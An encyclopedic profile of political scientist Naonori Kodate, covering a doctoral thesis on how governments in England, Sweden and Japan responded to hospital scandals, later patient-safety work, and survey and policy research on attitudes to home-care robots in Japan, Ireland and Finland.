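# Naonori Kodate: career and research on care robots

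## Who is Naonori Kodate, and what did Kodate study before robots?

Naonori Kodate (小舘尚文) is a Japanese political scientist at University College Dublin (UCD) who studies robots in the care of older people. Before robots, Kodate studied the politics of hospitals, and much of that work examined how governments respond when patients are harmed and the public finds out. Robots that lift or monitor frail people raise similar questions about safety and responsibility.

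A care robot is a machine that helps care for older, ill or disabled people, for example by lifting, carrying, monitoring or talking. A socially assistive robot helps through conversation, prompting or company and does no physical work. Long-term care is ongoing help with daily life, at home or in an institution, for people who cannot manage alone. Incident reporting is a system in which health staff record errors and near misses so their organisation can learn from them.

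Japan has pressing reasons to be interested in care robots. People aged 65 or over were 29.3 per cent of its population in September 2024, according to Japan's Statistics Bureau. The health ministry estimated that year that the country would need about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, roughly 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022.

GOLTC's *Naonori Kodate*, a profile on the website of the Global Observatory of Long-Term Care, lists four degrees for Kodate, none in engineering: a BA in international relations and an LL.M from the University of Tokyo, and a master's in European politics and policy and a doctorate in political science from the London School of Economics (LSE). Simon Hix and Martin Lodge supervised the doctorate. The LSE's Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, the LSE's Department of Government, Japanese foundations and the German Academic Exchange Service funded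 it.

### The doctoral thesis

In the thesis *Institutional logics and responsive government* (April 2008), Kodate asked how far political institutions limit what a government can do to its hospitals. Many scholars of the welfare state had argued that the limits are strong, because once a country has organised its hospitals in a certain way, doctors and politicians build their interests around the arrangement and reversing it becomes very hard. Political scientists call this path dependence. Kodate accepted much of this argument but thought it neglected what happens when the public turns on a government.

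Kodate chose countries that suited that question. England, Sweden and Japan are all unitary states with parliamentary government and health coverage for the whole population, so Kodate could set aside federalism, presidential elections and patchy insurance. They differ in who runs the hospitals. In England the state does, and the health secretary answers to Parliament for the National Health Service (NHS). Elected county councils run Swedish hospitals and raise most of the money for them. In Japan private owners provide most hospital care, social insurance pays for much of it, and ministers have rarely had to answer for what happens in hospitals. The Japan Medical Association, the main doctors' body, backed the long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and LDP governments largely left doctors alone.

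Kodate then sorted problems in the hospital sector by how much pressure each put on politicians and on the medical profession. This gave four types, with one episode of each per country, twelve in all.

| Problem | Pressure on politicians | Pressure on doctors | England | Sweden | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganising a local hospital | Low | Low | Kidderminster | Sunderby | Akune |
| Running public hospitals like companies | High | Low | Foundation hospitals | Sale of St Göran's, Stockholm | One agency for all national hospitals |
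| Checking hospital quality | Low | High | Star ratings | Doctors' quality registries | Voluntary accreditation |
| Malpractice | High | High | Bristol heart surgery | Neglect at a Solna care home | Wrong-patient surgery, Yokohama |

Kodate defined responsive government fairly narrowly. A central government was responsive if it took up a public demand, voiced by protesters or in the press, and answered with an announcement, a report, a new agency or a law. The definition did not cover whether officials then carried out the policy or whether it helped anyone.

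For each episode, Kodate predicted what the government would do and compared the prediction with what happened. Kodate considered three competing explanations. The government might respond because it feared losing votes, follow its experts and ignore the public, or react to newspaper criticism whatever the parties and experts wanted. Kodate drew on press archives and 62 interviews, conducted between 2004 and 2007, with 56 people, including doctors, civil servants, hospital managers and four former health ministers.

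Events around local hospitals and corporatisation mostly went as each country's institutions would suggest. In England, voters near Kidderminster replaced a former junior minister with an independent candidate, and the government then became more careful about local closures. The same government got foundation hospitals, which have more freedom from central control, through Parliament despite a revolt by its own members. Japanese officials turned the national hospitals into a single agency despite critical coverage. The exception was Sweden, where Stockholm's council sold an acute hospital to a private company and the national government passed a law to stop further sales of that kind.

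On malpractice, however, the central government in all three countries acted quickly and intervened in matters it normally left to others. This led Kodate to the main claim of the thesis, that governments can override the limits of their institutions when a technical issue becomes salient. A technical issue is one that does not redistribute money or services between groups. Kodate measured salience, the amount of public attention an issue receives, by newspaper coverage.

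The Swedish malpractice case already concerned the care of older people. In October 1997 a nurse, Sarah Wägnert, told a television programme that residents of a privately run care home in Solna lay unattended for hours, some with untreated cuts and bruises. A law had required Swedish hospitals to report incidents since the 1930s, but care homes had no equivalent. Although municipalities were responsible for care homes, the national government extended incident reporting to them in a law named after the nurse, Lex Sarah.

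### Yokohama and Bristol

The Japanese case illustrates the argument most clearly. On 11 January 1999 staff at Yokohama City University Hospital confused two patients, one due for heart surgery and the other for a lung operation. Surgeons performed the wrong operation on each, and both patients died within the year.

Japanese governments had left such cases to the courts. Families sued, and the health ministry's disciplinary council normally waited for a verdict before punishing a doctor. Based on the institutions alone, Kodate expected the central government to do very little. But three-quarters of the newspaper articles in the sample mentioned the government, a far higher share than usual for Japanese hospital stories, and 21 per cent criticised it.

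The hospital told the mayor's office on the day of the operations and the police a day later, but it did not tell the ministry. Its director at first promised only an internal inquiry whose results would not be made public. By early February the ministry had announced a working group on preventing such mistakes, and the group's report went to hospitals across the country in May. The hospital's official status was a greater embarrassment, because it was one of 82 "advanced treatment hospitals", which brought higher fees and tax relief, and the ministry had no power to revoke the title. Officials had to advise the city to give it up, which the mayor did on 1 July, and they then changed the rules so that the ministry could revoke the title itself. In February 2000 the city applied to regain the title, but the ministry's council refused in March because the hospital's deputy director had said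 the operations were not necessarily in vain. A ministry survey found that only a third of the 82 hospitals had a committee for preventing accidents.

Over 18 months, nine of thirteen babies died after surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary performed a new heart operation on them. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had noticed a high death rate among babies there as early as 1990. In June 1998 the health secretary, Frank Dobson, announced a public inquiry, and from that October hospitals had to publish their death rates. The National Patient Safety Agency followed in 2001.

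Both governments thus increased their control over the medical profession, but in Japan it was press criticism that led a ministry that usually stayed out to intervene. Bristol received only moderate coverage, spread over eleven years, and 14 per cent of the articles criticised the government. Most of the blame fell on doctors and their self-regulatory body, the General Medical Council. The Labour ministers who took office in 1997 acted before they could be blamed.

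This makes Bristol a difficult case for the claim about salience, and Kodate conceded in the final chapter that salience alone did not make governments respond. Kodate's explanation there relies on "institutional vulnerability", the weak point in a health system that a scandal exposes. The idea fits all three countries, but partly because its meaning varies. For England it sometimes means that ministers are exposed to blame and sometimes that doctors are free from outside control. Kodate also chose episodes that had drawn the heaviest national coverage of their type, so the thesis has no little-noticed scandals for comparison. It gives good grounds for thinking that governments can break with their institutions under pressure, but weaker grounds for saying how much coverage that takes.

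### Counting newspaper articles

Two years later, Kodate returned to the third problem in the table, how a country checks the quality of its hospitals, in *Events, Public Discourses and Responsive Government* (2010), a sole-authored article in the *Journal of Public Policy*. Kodate wanted to know why the three countries' checking systems had not grown alike, even though all three said they wanted better care.

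Kodate manually searched one liberal broadsheet per country, the *Guardian*, *Dagens Nyheter* and *Asahi Shimbun*, for articles from January 1995 to December 2005 containing "quality" together with either "hospital" or "health care". Kodate discarded irrelevant articles and coded the rest as positive, neutral or negative towards the government and towards the medical profession. Independent native speakers rechecked the coding. Interviews helped to establish whether a given event had led to a given decision.

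English coverage jumped in 1998, the year the Bristol inquiry was announced, and never again fell below 20 articles a year. Ministers took charge of the subject and insisted on measures that patients could understand at a glance. This led to star ratings, first published in 2001, which officials also used to name and shame the managers of poorly performing hospitals. Hospitals were suspected of manipulating their figures to win stars, and the government dropped the scheme in 2005.

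Sweden produced fewer than ten articles even in its busiest year. Doctors there ran voluntary registries of treatment results, mainly to learn from one another. The national government supported the registries but resisted hospital rankings. In 2003 a television programme asked the hospitals for their death rates, and most declined. After the outcry that followed, the doctors running the registries agreed to publish some results, but the registries remained a tool for doctors.

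In Japan a council co-financed by the medical association and the health ministry had offered hospitals voluntary accreditation since 1995. It published the names of hospitals that passed but not those that failed, and after five years it had certified only four per cent of hospitals. Magazines and private firms filled the gap in information with their own rankings. One guide to the best hospitals in the Tokyo region sold 220,000 copies in 2003. From 2000 the balance of criticism in *Asahi Shimbun* shifted from the government towards doctors, and Kodate thought that the popular rankings helped to keep the focus on doctors.

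Kodate concluded that scandals and press attention could push a government to act, but that how it acted depended on who ran the hospitals and how closely ministers worked with doctors. In Sweden and Japan, events led to quick adjustments but did not change the direction of policy. The article takes a more cautious position than the thesis, which emphasized how similar the three governments became under pressure, and it gives institutions a much larger role. The two are compatible, since hospital quality rarely causes as much alarm as a patient's death.

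Kodate used these article counts because the three countries had no comparable opinion polls for the years studied. The counts show when editors thought a subject worth printing and whom the articles blamed, but they do not measure what the public thought. A single liberal newspaper reaches only some readers, and Kodate acknowledged that national styles of reporting could affect the share of negative articles. There were fewer than ten Swedish articles a year, so one hostile article changes the percentage by more than ten points, and Kodate had to widen the Swedish search to other newspapers and television. Policy can also cause coverage, because a minister's announcement generates articles. Heavy coverage need not lead to a policy, either. Kodate noted in the thesis that Japanese newspapers often wrote about waiting lists, though the Japanese government never had a clear policy on them.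 The same cautions apply to Kodate's later study of newspaper articles about care robots.

### Patient safety at King's, and a second look at Japan

When the article came out in November 2010, Kodate was a research associate in the risk programme of the Patient Safety and Service Quality Research Centre at King's College London. England's National Institute for Health Research supported the centre. Patient safety research deals with the harm that care itself causes, and incident reporting became one of Kodate's lasting interests in the field. The Japanese scandals had shown that staff are reluctant to report a mistake if the record may end a career or bring in the police.

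That difficulty recurs throughout the later history of the Yokohama reforms. Kodate (2018), by then at UCD, traced the reforms over two decades in *Regulating risks in healthcare in Japan*, another sole-authored article, published in *Contemporary Japan*. Kodate used policy documents and six newspapers from 1997 to 2016 to examine whether Japanese doctors were losing the right to regulate themselves, which British doctors had largely lost.

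A month after the Yokohama operations, a nurse at Tokyo Metropolitan Hirō Hospital injected a patient with disinfectant instead of saline, and the patient died within two hours. Japanese law required doctors to report any "unnatural death" to the police, and in 2004 the Supreme Court convicted the hospital's head of failing to do so. In 2006 police arrested a gynaecologist in Fukushima over a patient's death, and a court acquitted the gynaecologist in 2008. Japan was already short of gynaecologists, so the arrest turned much of the public debate in the doctors' favour. The debate had started over how to protect patients but shifted largely to protecting doctors from prosecution.

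In the thesis, Kodate had treated the ministry's 2007 plan for an independent body on medical accidents as a radical departure. The plan then stalled. The LDP lost control of the upper house that summer, the opposition wrote a rival proposal, and doctors split between the two. In a July 2008 survey by a website for doctors, 43.1 per cent preferred the opposition's version and 13.2 per cent the ministry's. A new government took office in 2009 and made little progress on it. Parliament passed a law only in 2014, when the LDP was back in power and public anger had long faded. The law was much closer to a design the medical association had proposed in 2011.

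Under the system that began in October 2015, a hospital investigates an unexpected death, then reports to the family and to an outside body that grew out of a project of the medical societies. The aim is to learn from accidents without punishing anyone, which is also the usual argument for incident reporting. But the hospital decides whether a death was unexpected, and it does not have to give the family its written report. Hospitals reported 388 deaths in the first year, fewer than forecast, and a total of 1,028 by June 2018.

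Kodate judged that professional self-regulation had survived almost intact. Press attention had started the reforms, as the thesis predicts, but it faded too soon to shape them, and Japanese patients had no strong political channel for keeping up the pressure. This outcome could not have been seen using the older definition of responsiveness, which covered events only up to the announcement or the law. The ministry did keep some of what it gained in 1999. In 2015, after serious incidents at Gunma University Hospital and Tokyo Women's Medical University Hospital, it stripped both of the advanced-treatment title, which it had earlier been unable to take from Yokohama.

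## How did Kodate come to study care robots, and with whom?

Kodate moved from King's College London to UCD in the early 2010s and gradually began studying robots there, mostly with partners in Japan. In 2015 Kodate was a lecturer in social policy. An author note from about that time on the Portobello Bookshop's website describes health care as Kodate's main interest and lists a co-edited book on maternity services, but no work on robots.

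By May 2021, Kodate's job title had changed to Associate Professor in Social Policy and Social Robotics, according to UCD's *PODCAST Beyond Japan Episode #36* (2021), a notice of an interview about robots in elder care. Social robotics deals with robots that interact with people. Kodate works in UCD's School of Social Policy, Social Work and Social Justice, not in an engineering school. Kodate was the school's director of research in December 2023, according to UCD (2023).

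Sources from 2026 give different ranks for Kodate. The GOLTC profile still listed "Associate Professor" in July, but the Embassy of Japan in Ireland's *Japan and Ireland; "Human-centred Robotics and AI"* (2026) used "Professor at UCD" in August. The Japanese version, *人間中心のロボティクスとAI* (2026), uses *kyōju*, the word for a full professor, where an associate professor would normally be *junkyōju*. Kodate may have been promoted during 2026, or the embassy may have used the higher title as a diplomatic courtesy. UCD used "Assoc. Profs." for Kodate and a colleague in a December 2025 news item on the 50th anniversary of Chiba University's nursing school. Associate professor is the safer title until UCD states otherwise.

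Kodate is also the founding director of the UCD Centre for Japanese Studies. The university's Academic Council approved the centre in April 2020, but the pandemic delayed the launch, and UCD (2021) reported that staff opened it with five webinars. It has no central funding, according to the UCD Centre for Japanese Studies' *Annual Report 2024* (2024), and earns some of its income by running the Japanese Language Proficiency Test in Ireland. Its members work in subjects including physics, history and veterinary medicine. The centre helps the robot research mainly by giving visiting colleagues from Japan a base. Hasheem Mannan, a health-systems researcher at UCD, was its acting director in December 2025, though the embassy's Japanese report still described Kodate as its head the following August.

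### From hospital policy to robots

UCD's *Nao Kodate* summarises an October 2024 webinar in which Kodate explained an interest in robots. Kodate said policy must be based on evidence but is pointless if the people who deliver care do not adopt it. Kodate also thought the safe use of new technology in care was too large a problem for one discipline, and by then had worked with care professionals and engineers for more than a decade.

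Kodate's robot research began with human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave towards each other. Kodate then visited nursing homes and found that staff were using the robots for practical help and also to build connections among themselves. This made Kodate more interested in how people in the homes dealt with one another.

Kodate gave a similar account in a lecture in Japan in January 2024. According to Ritsumeikan University's *Open research "Welfare Robots and the Future of Care"*, Kodate described working at two levels. At the first, Kodate compares the welfare policies of different countries and examines why they differ. At the second, Kodate looks for ways to fix mismatches that appear when hospitals and care providers try to carry out a policy. The doctoral thesis belongs to the first level because it followed policies only until they were announced or became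 law, while most of the robot research belongs to the second.

Neither account describes a particular event that started the robot work, and the dates don't quite match. "More than a decade" in 2024 would mean a start in 2014 or earlier, but Kodate's collaboration with engineer Wenwei Yu began in 2016, and the earliest robot papers on UCD's project list date from 2018. Kodate may have been counting earlier work with hospital staff on patient safety.

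Kodate's publications on the earlier subject and on robots also overlap for a long period. Kodate's article on the regulation of Japanese doctors came out in 2018, the same year as the first robot papers. In both subjects, a policy can fail because of how staff respond to it. A ministry can require hospitals to set up incident reporting, but staff who fear punishment will not file honest reports. It can also subsidise a robot that care workers then don't use. This comparison is an inference from the two bodies of work, but it fits Kodate's stated interest in the gap between policy and practice.

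Two publications from the years in between point towards the later work on care robots. *Japanese Women in Science and Engineering* (2015) is a history of women in those fields and of changes in policy towards them. Naonori Kodate wrote it with Kashiko Kodate, an emeritus professor of mathematical and physical science who ran a photonics company and had directed the gender equality bureau of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The book gave Naonori Kodate an early subject in technology policy, and the interest lasted, with a lecture at Ritsumeikan in May 2024 entitled "Care Technology, STEM Education and Gender".

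The second, *Bringing the family in through the back door* (2017), is an article Kodate wrote with Virpi Timonen, a scholar of ageing then at Trinity College Dublin. They argued that long-term care policies in Asia and Europe had quietly expanded the care that families provide. This matters for care robots because a robot in an older person's home also affects the relatives who help there. Kodate and colleagues later surveyed family carers, as well as older people and professionals, for their opinions on home-care robots.

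### Nurses and an engineer at Chiba

Kodate's largest group of collaborators is at Chiba University, east of Tokyo. Wenwei Yu works at its Center for Frontier Medical Engineering and Sayuri Suwa in its Graduate School of Nursing. Both visited Dublin in November 2016 with funding for the 60th anniversary of diplomatic relations between Ireland and Japan, and the two universities signed a cooperation agreement during the visit. Mina Ishimaru, also in nursing at Chiba, and Mayuko Tsujimura, now at Shiga University of Medical Science, joined later.

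Yu provides the engineering expertise that Kodate lacks. The nurses contribute knowledge of day-to-day care, and they have also broadened the subject. Ishimaru leads a project on "caring communities" with older people in Montreal and Higashi-Chiba, which has little to do with machines. UCD's *Chiba University delegation's meeting with Ambassador of Ireland in Japan* (2025) describes a seminar planned for October 2025 in Dublin and at a community centre in County Wicklow, which grew out of this partnership.

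The first big joint project was a questionnaire on home-care robots in Japan, Ireland and Finland, funded by a Pfizer research programme. Kodate coordinated with the Japanese and Finnish teams and ran the Irish part with Sarah Donnelly, a social work researcher at UCD. Social workers deal directly with older people and their families, who were among those the survey needed to reach.

Hiroo Ide, a project associate professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, co-authored the Irish study. Kodate was a visiting researcher there, according to the institute's *A research paper from Visiting Researcher Kodate and Assoc. Prof. Ide's group*. Ide was also first author of a 2021 article with Kodate and the Chiba researchers on whether robots could help with Japan's "care crisis". That question is closer to Kodate's training in policy than to nursing or engineering.

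In November 2024 Chiba's engineering centre appointed Kodate an adjunct research professor. UCD's *Dr Naonori Kodate appointed as Adjunct Research Professor* (2024) describes the appointment as recognition of the projects Kodate and Yu led together, and says further work on robots in homes and communities is expected.

### Care homes in Tokyo

Kodate worked on studies inside care homes with a separate, much smaller group that includes Kazuko Obayashi and Shigeru Masuyama of Tokyo Medical University. Obayashi directs Tokyo Seishin-kai, a social welfare corporation, which is a type of non-profit that runs many Japanese care homes. Obayashi was a professor of healthcare management at Nihon Fukushi University until March 2024 and then joined Kodate's centre in Dublin as a visiting researcher.

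One of the group's first papers was Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama's *Enhancing older people's activity and participation with socially assistive robots* (2018), which tested robots in several homes. Later papers covered sleep monitors, a soft talking robot and the use of robots during the pandemic. Obayashi is first author and Kodate second on all six journal articles that UCD lists for the group between 2018 and 2021. Kodate is first author on the Irish survey and on a study of newspaper coverage. This suggests that Obayashi led the trials and Kodate the research on opinion and policy, although author order is only a rough guide to who did what.

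Obayashi's position made it much easier to study robots in daily use, because outside researchers often struggle to get into care homes. It also meant that someone who manages care services helped to judge technology designed for them. Kodate is affiliated with a research centre in Nishi-Tokyo that Obayashi directs, so he is not a complete outsider either. These ties don't make the results wrong, but independent teams should repeat the trials.

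In *Systems Thinking for Global Health* (2022), a book edited with Frédérique Vallières, Fiona Larkan and Mannan, Kodate combined the care-home research with an older interest in how organisations work. Systems thinking treats an organisation as a set of connected parts, where a change in one affects others. Kodate, Obayashi, Mannan and Masuyama contributed a chapter that considers robots in a Japanese nursing home alongside the home's organisational culture and quality of care.

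### Paris

Kodate has been affiliated since 2018 with the Fondation France-Japon, a research foundation at the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences (EHESS) in Paris. Kodate's main partner there is Sébastien Lechevalier, an economist who studies Japan. Lechevalier brings in questions about industry and innovation that nursing research rarely covers, such as who decides which care technologies companies develop.

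In 2024 Kodate was a visiting professor at EHESS as part of a three-year project on capitalism, technology and health, which had members in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Lechevalier leads INNOVCARE, a project that compares innovation in elderly care in France and Japan. It runs from 2024 to 2028 with about 3.5 million euros from the French government. The UCD centre's annual report credits Kodate with a "vital role" in winning that money, though Kodate directs the centre. Since May 2023, Lechevalier, Tsujimura and Kodate have also run a study of a transfer robot in a Toyota hospital.

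### The Toyota Foundation project

By then, most of these people had worked together on *Harmonisation towards the establishment of Person-centred, Robotics-aided Care System*, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Person-centred care is arranged around the recipient's wishes and life rather than a list of tasks. The Toyota Foundation, a grant-making body that the carmaker set up in 1974, funded the project. Kodate led it, with fifteen other investigators from Ireland, Japan, Hong Kong and France.

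The project aimed to find what helps or hinders the use of robots in care, and to draw up a "roadmap" for people and care robots living together at home. UCD's *Harmonisation towards the establishment of Person-centred, Robotics-aided Care System* describes two phases. In the first, the researchers would compare culture and policy in the four places and interview policymakers and care professionals. In the second, they would put a monitoring system with biosensors, along with robotic animals and simpler toy ones, into one nursing home in Ireland and one in Japan for three months. They planned to measure the effects on residents, staff and families with a standard assessment such as InterRAI, which scores a person's health and care needs.

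The first phase went largely to plan. The team carried out 52 interviews and added a study of newspaper articles from 2001 to 2020, for which it also collected British coverage. The second phase changed. According to UCD's *Euro-Asia Comparison of Care-Technology Innovation Policies*, the team tested an air-purifying robot made by engineers at Trinity College Dublin, first in a Dublin home for older people from March to May 2022 and then in Tokyo that June. Pranav Kohli, an anthropologist, observed how people in a home responded to it. The change was sensible because the pandemic had made clean air an urgent concern, but the team could not learn from an air purifier whether residents benefit from robotic animals or constant monitoring.

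The project description also treats wider use of care technology as certain and calls such technology "essential" for person-centred care when resources are limited. This made it easier to ask how robots should enter care than whether the money would do more good if spent on staff. The researchers did become more critical of their own methods. They wrote that the earlier survey had shown the limits of questionnaires, and they chose long interviews with experts for this project.

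### A film about the same question

The Toyota Foundation project also resulted in a 35-minute documentary, *Circuits of Care: Ageing and Japan's Robot Revolution* (2021). David Prendergast, an anthropologist and professor of science, technology and society at Maynooth University, directed it, and Kodate produced it. They filmed in Tokyo in autumn 2019, but the film also covers how care homes used technology during the pandemic.

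Prendergast meets researchers developing walking supports, companion robots and sensor networks for nursing homes. Older people and care workers describe what the machines do for them and what trouble they cause. UCD's *Documentary Film "Circuits of Care"* (2021) reports that the film won Best Documentary at the Long Story Shorts International Film Festival, and that Kodate joined screenings and discussions between April and June 2021. A film can show a resident's reaction to a robot more vividly than a questionnaire can, but the film-makers choose which reactions to include.

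### The 2026 conference in Dublin

UCD hosted the seventh Robophilosophy conference from 11 to 14 August 2026. Philosophers, engineers and social scientists discuss robots in society at these conferences, and the 2026 theme was "Connected Futures: Nature, Robots, and Society". The organisers asked, among other things, who should answer for the decisions of autonomous machines and how automation would change "caring relationships". Robophilosophy's *The Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction* lists the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the legal scholar Ryan Calo among the plenary speakers.

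Kodate opened and moderated a session on 12 August about bringing "human-centred" robotics and AI from industry into wider use. Hideki Kajima of Toyota Motor Europe gave the keynote. Toyota Motor Corporation was by then paying for the hospital study with Lechevalier and Tsujimura. Kajima used three examples of robots in Japan, in hospitals, on construction sites and in basketball, to explain Toyota's people-centred practice of *kaizen*, or constant small improvements.

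Manabu Miyagawa, Japan's ambassador to Ireland, spoke before Kajima. Miyagawa had served in Denmark from 2019 to 2022 and recalled hearing there that the country had done well with information technology because its people trusted one another and their government. Miyagawa suggested that this trust might extend to robots, described human-centred AI as the "backbone" of Japan's basic AI plan, updated in July, and called for Japan, Ireland and the EU to work more closely on robotics. The embassy's report lists Kodate as moderator but includes none of Kodate's own views, so the session is better evidence of Kodate's connections with industry and government than of Kodate's opinion of either.

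## What have Kodate and colleagues found about attitudes to care robots?

In the surveys Kodate worked on, most respondents in Japan and Ireland, and just over half in Finland, were open to robots in home care. Irish and Finnish respondents also wanted a guarantee that they could still have a person care for them, while Japanese respondents put safety first. Kodate led the Irish questionnaire and an analysis of newspapers. Colleagues in Japan led the other studies, and Kodate was one of many co-authors.

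The questionnaires are about home-care robots, meaning those used in a person's own home. The definition covers any device or system that monitors older people or supports them and their carers, for example by talking with them, helping with daily tasks or managing medicines. A sensor that alerts a relative at night would count, so a person could be open to home-care robots without wanting a machine to lift or wash them.

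### The Irish questionnaire

In *Home-care robots*, Kodate, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) found that 125 of the 178 people in their analysis of attitudes in Ireland, or 70.2 per cent, were open to the use of home-care robots, with almost no difference between men and women. They had hypothesised that Irish people knew little about such robots and that most would view them negatively. They were right about the first part, as 81 per cent had never used a robot and 44 per cent had never seen one.

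Age Action Ireland, an advocacy charity for older people, sent the questionnaire to 1,154 members, and about one in ten of these questionnaires led to a usable response. The Irish Gerontological Society invited its members, mostly professionals in the care of older people, to answer online. The analysis covers 114 older people, 56 professionals and only eight family carers.

Kodate also predicted that people who provide care would be keener on robots. Of the 38 respondents who looked after someone in their private lives, 76.3 per cent would use a robot to help care for a relative, against 51.4 per cent of the other 140. The two groups did not differ on using one for themselves. Kodate and colleagues thought the carers' interest came partly from need, because Irish care services have been underfunded for years. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because nearly a fifth of the non-carers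 left the question about relatives blank. Of those who answered, a little under two-thirds said yes.

Professionals were also more willing than older people to use a robot when caring for their own family (almost 70 per cent, compared with 48 per cent). More than nine in ten professionals wanted robots to do practical jobs such as spotting obstacles on the floor and checking that someone had taken their medicine. Older people particularly wanted a robot to observe and record changes in their physical and mental condition, which was the only one of fifteen functions that they rated higher than professionals did.

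The private carers put more weight than other respondents on a guarantee of human care and on laws about who is responsible for accidents. Kodate and colleagues acknowledged that most respondents had never used the machines they were giving opinions on, and that several people had not finished the questionnaire because the questions were unfamiliar to them. They may well have been less interested in robots than the people who finished.

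### Safety in Japan, human care in Ireland and Finland

The Irish answers came from a larger survey that the team ran in Japan, Ireland and Finland between November 2018 and February 2019. Suwa, Tsujimura and colleagues (2020) published the first comparison in *Exploring Perceptions toward Home-Care Robots for Older People*. Suwa was first author and managed the project, although UCD lists Kodate as principal investigator in its *Exploring perceptions toward home-care robots for older people*. Kodate helped design the study, collect the data and draft the article.

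The survey drew 1,004 responses, 528 from Japan, 296 from Ireland and 180 from Finland. The Japanese respondents lived in one prefecture in the region around Tokyo and received the questionnaire through home-care offices. Most of the Finnish questionnaires went to a largely rural region in the west. About one in ten questionnaires came back in Japan and one in eight in Finland.

| Share of respondents (per cent) | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
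|---|---|---|---|
| Would use a home-care robot when receiving care | 72 | 69 | 53 |
| Would use one when caring for family | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Have used a robot developed for care | 9.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Would join in developing robots to help others | 69.9 | 81.8 | 67.5 |
| Family should decide if the user cannot | 93.7 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| A health professional should assess and decide | 44.6 | 74 | 61 |

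The team also asked people how important various features of a robot were. Safety came first in Japan, where 97.9 per cent called it important, followed by performance and cost. In Ireland and Finland, the top item was a guaranteed entitlement to human care whether or not the person uses a robot, which 89.0 and 93.4 per cent respectively called important. According to Ritsumeikan University, Kodate described this in a January 2024 lecture as a right to human social interaction, but the questionnaire item referred more narrowly to receiving human care.

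The survey provides good evidence that Irish and Finnish respondents wanted the guarantee, but it doesn't show that Japanese respondents were indifferent to it. People rated each feature separately, so a Japanese respondent could call both safety and human care important, and many probably did. Small differences can also change the rankings. In Ireland, human care ranked above a robot's capacity to improve wellbeing by only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one person's answer in a sample of this size.

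The countries differed more clearly over who should decide when the user could not. About nine in ten respondents in each country thought the user should choose whether to have a robot. If the user could not choose, Japanese respondents overwhelmingly wanted the family to decide, while Irish respondents were much more willing than Japanese ones to let a health professional do so. Suwa and colleagues linked the Japanese preference to Japanese law, which makes relatives responsible for supervising a person who cannot make decisions.

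### Do 70 per cent of the Irish public accept care robots?

In August 2023 UCD announced that more than 70 per cent of "the Irish public" would let care robots look after older people. The headline of UCD's *Majority of Ireland willing to allow 'care robots' to look after elderly* (2023) went further and referred to a majority of Ireland. UCD repeated the claim about the public in *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* (2025).

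In the survey, 208 of the 296 Irish participants (70.3 per cent) said they were "open to" care robots. The question was milder than the headline, because the category included monitors and medicine reminders and people were only asked if they were open to it. Almost half of the participants were care workers, and the rest were mainly older people and family carers recruited through Age Action, so the sample largely left out younger adults with no connection to care. Suwa and colleagues warned in 2020 that their data did not represent any of the three countries.

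Kodate and colleagues cited a 2017 European Commission poll of the general public, in which 26 per cent of Irish respondents were comfortable with robots providing services to them. That poll asked a different question, so its result doesn't contradict the 70 per cent figure. But it is a better guide to Irish public opinion, and it doesn't support a figure that high. An accurate headline would have said that most of a few hundred older people, carers and care workers were open to home-care robots.

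### What the statistical models add

Two later articles looked for patterns behind the same answers. Hiroo Ide was first author of both, and Kodate was fourth of fourteen authors. The first, *Developing a model to explain users' ethical perceptions* (Ide, Suwa and colleagues, 2023), appeared online in July 2023 and in the January 2024 volume of its journal. It examined whether people in the three countries organise their ethical views about robots in the same way.

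Ide and colleagues assumed that eleven questions reflected four underlying attitudes: towards collecting personal information, using it for care, passing on processed versions of it, and taking part in the development of robots. If so, people who accept one way of collecting images should tend to accept the others. They tested this with confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the correlations between answers that the assumption implies with those in the data. One measure of the mismatch is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where a lower number means a better fit. They treated values below 0.05 as good and below 0.08 as acceptable.

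Their first version scored 0.082. They then moved one question to a different group and dropped another, which asked about sharing information with a trusted person outside the family. These changes lowered the score to 0.061. The final version fitted the data from Finland best, at 0.055, followed by Japan at 0.077. Ireland scored 0.089, above the limit they had set.

Double counting caused part of the problem. The 1,132 "responses" that Chiba University's *Care Robots* (2023) reported came from 886 people, because respondents who were both older people and family carers appeared in the data twice. When Ide and colleagues counted each person once, the Irish score improved to 0.076.

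Ide and colleagues' claim that the model is universal is too strong, because they studied only three countries and tested the model on the same answers they used to adjust it. The model also can't explain how ethical views affect willingness to use robots, as Chiba University announced it could, because it sorts answers about ethics and doesn't include the questions on willingness. It does show that wanting to help develop robots is fairly separate from views on personal data. Irish respondents were the keenest to take part in development but the most reluctant to let others reuse processed data such as blurred images, which developers would probably need.

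In the second article, *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland. They used multivariate regression, which estimates how strongly each answer is associated with willingness when the other answers in the model stay the same. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. A coefficient of 0.2 means that people one standard deviation higher on that answer were, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more willing to use a robot.

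| Answer linked to willingness | Japan | Ireland | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in news about robots | 0.262 | 0.445 | 0.212 |
| Positive impression of robots | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.319 |
| Willingness to take part in development | 0.188 | 0.222 | 0.263 |

Only these three answers mattered in all three countries. With a few others, they accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in willingness in Japan, 53 per cent in Ireland and 50 per cent in Finland. The result is partly circular, since people who like robots and read about them would naturally be more willing to use one. It also does not show that inviting people to help design a robot makes them want it, because people who already want robots may be more likely to volunteer.

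The table does not include views on personal data. Ide and colleagues found that these views were associated with willingness when tested alone, but none of the three attitudes to data remained in the final models. Once general feelings about robots were taken into account, views on privacy did little to distinguish willing participants from unwilling ones in these samples. Privacy may still matter a great deal for which robots people accept and on what terms.

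Some answers mattered in only one country: convenience and help with moving around in Japan, alerts to relatives and support staff in Ireland, and design in Finland. Ide and colleagues attributed the Finnish result to the country's reputation for design. A sample of 170 people is weak support for these conclusions, especially as the team screened about forty possible predictors, some of which could have passed by chance.

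### Who may have the data?

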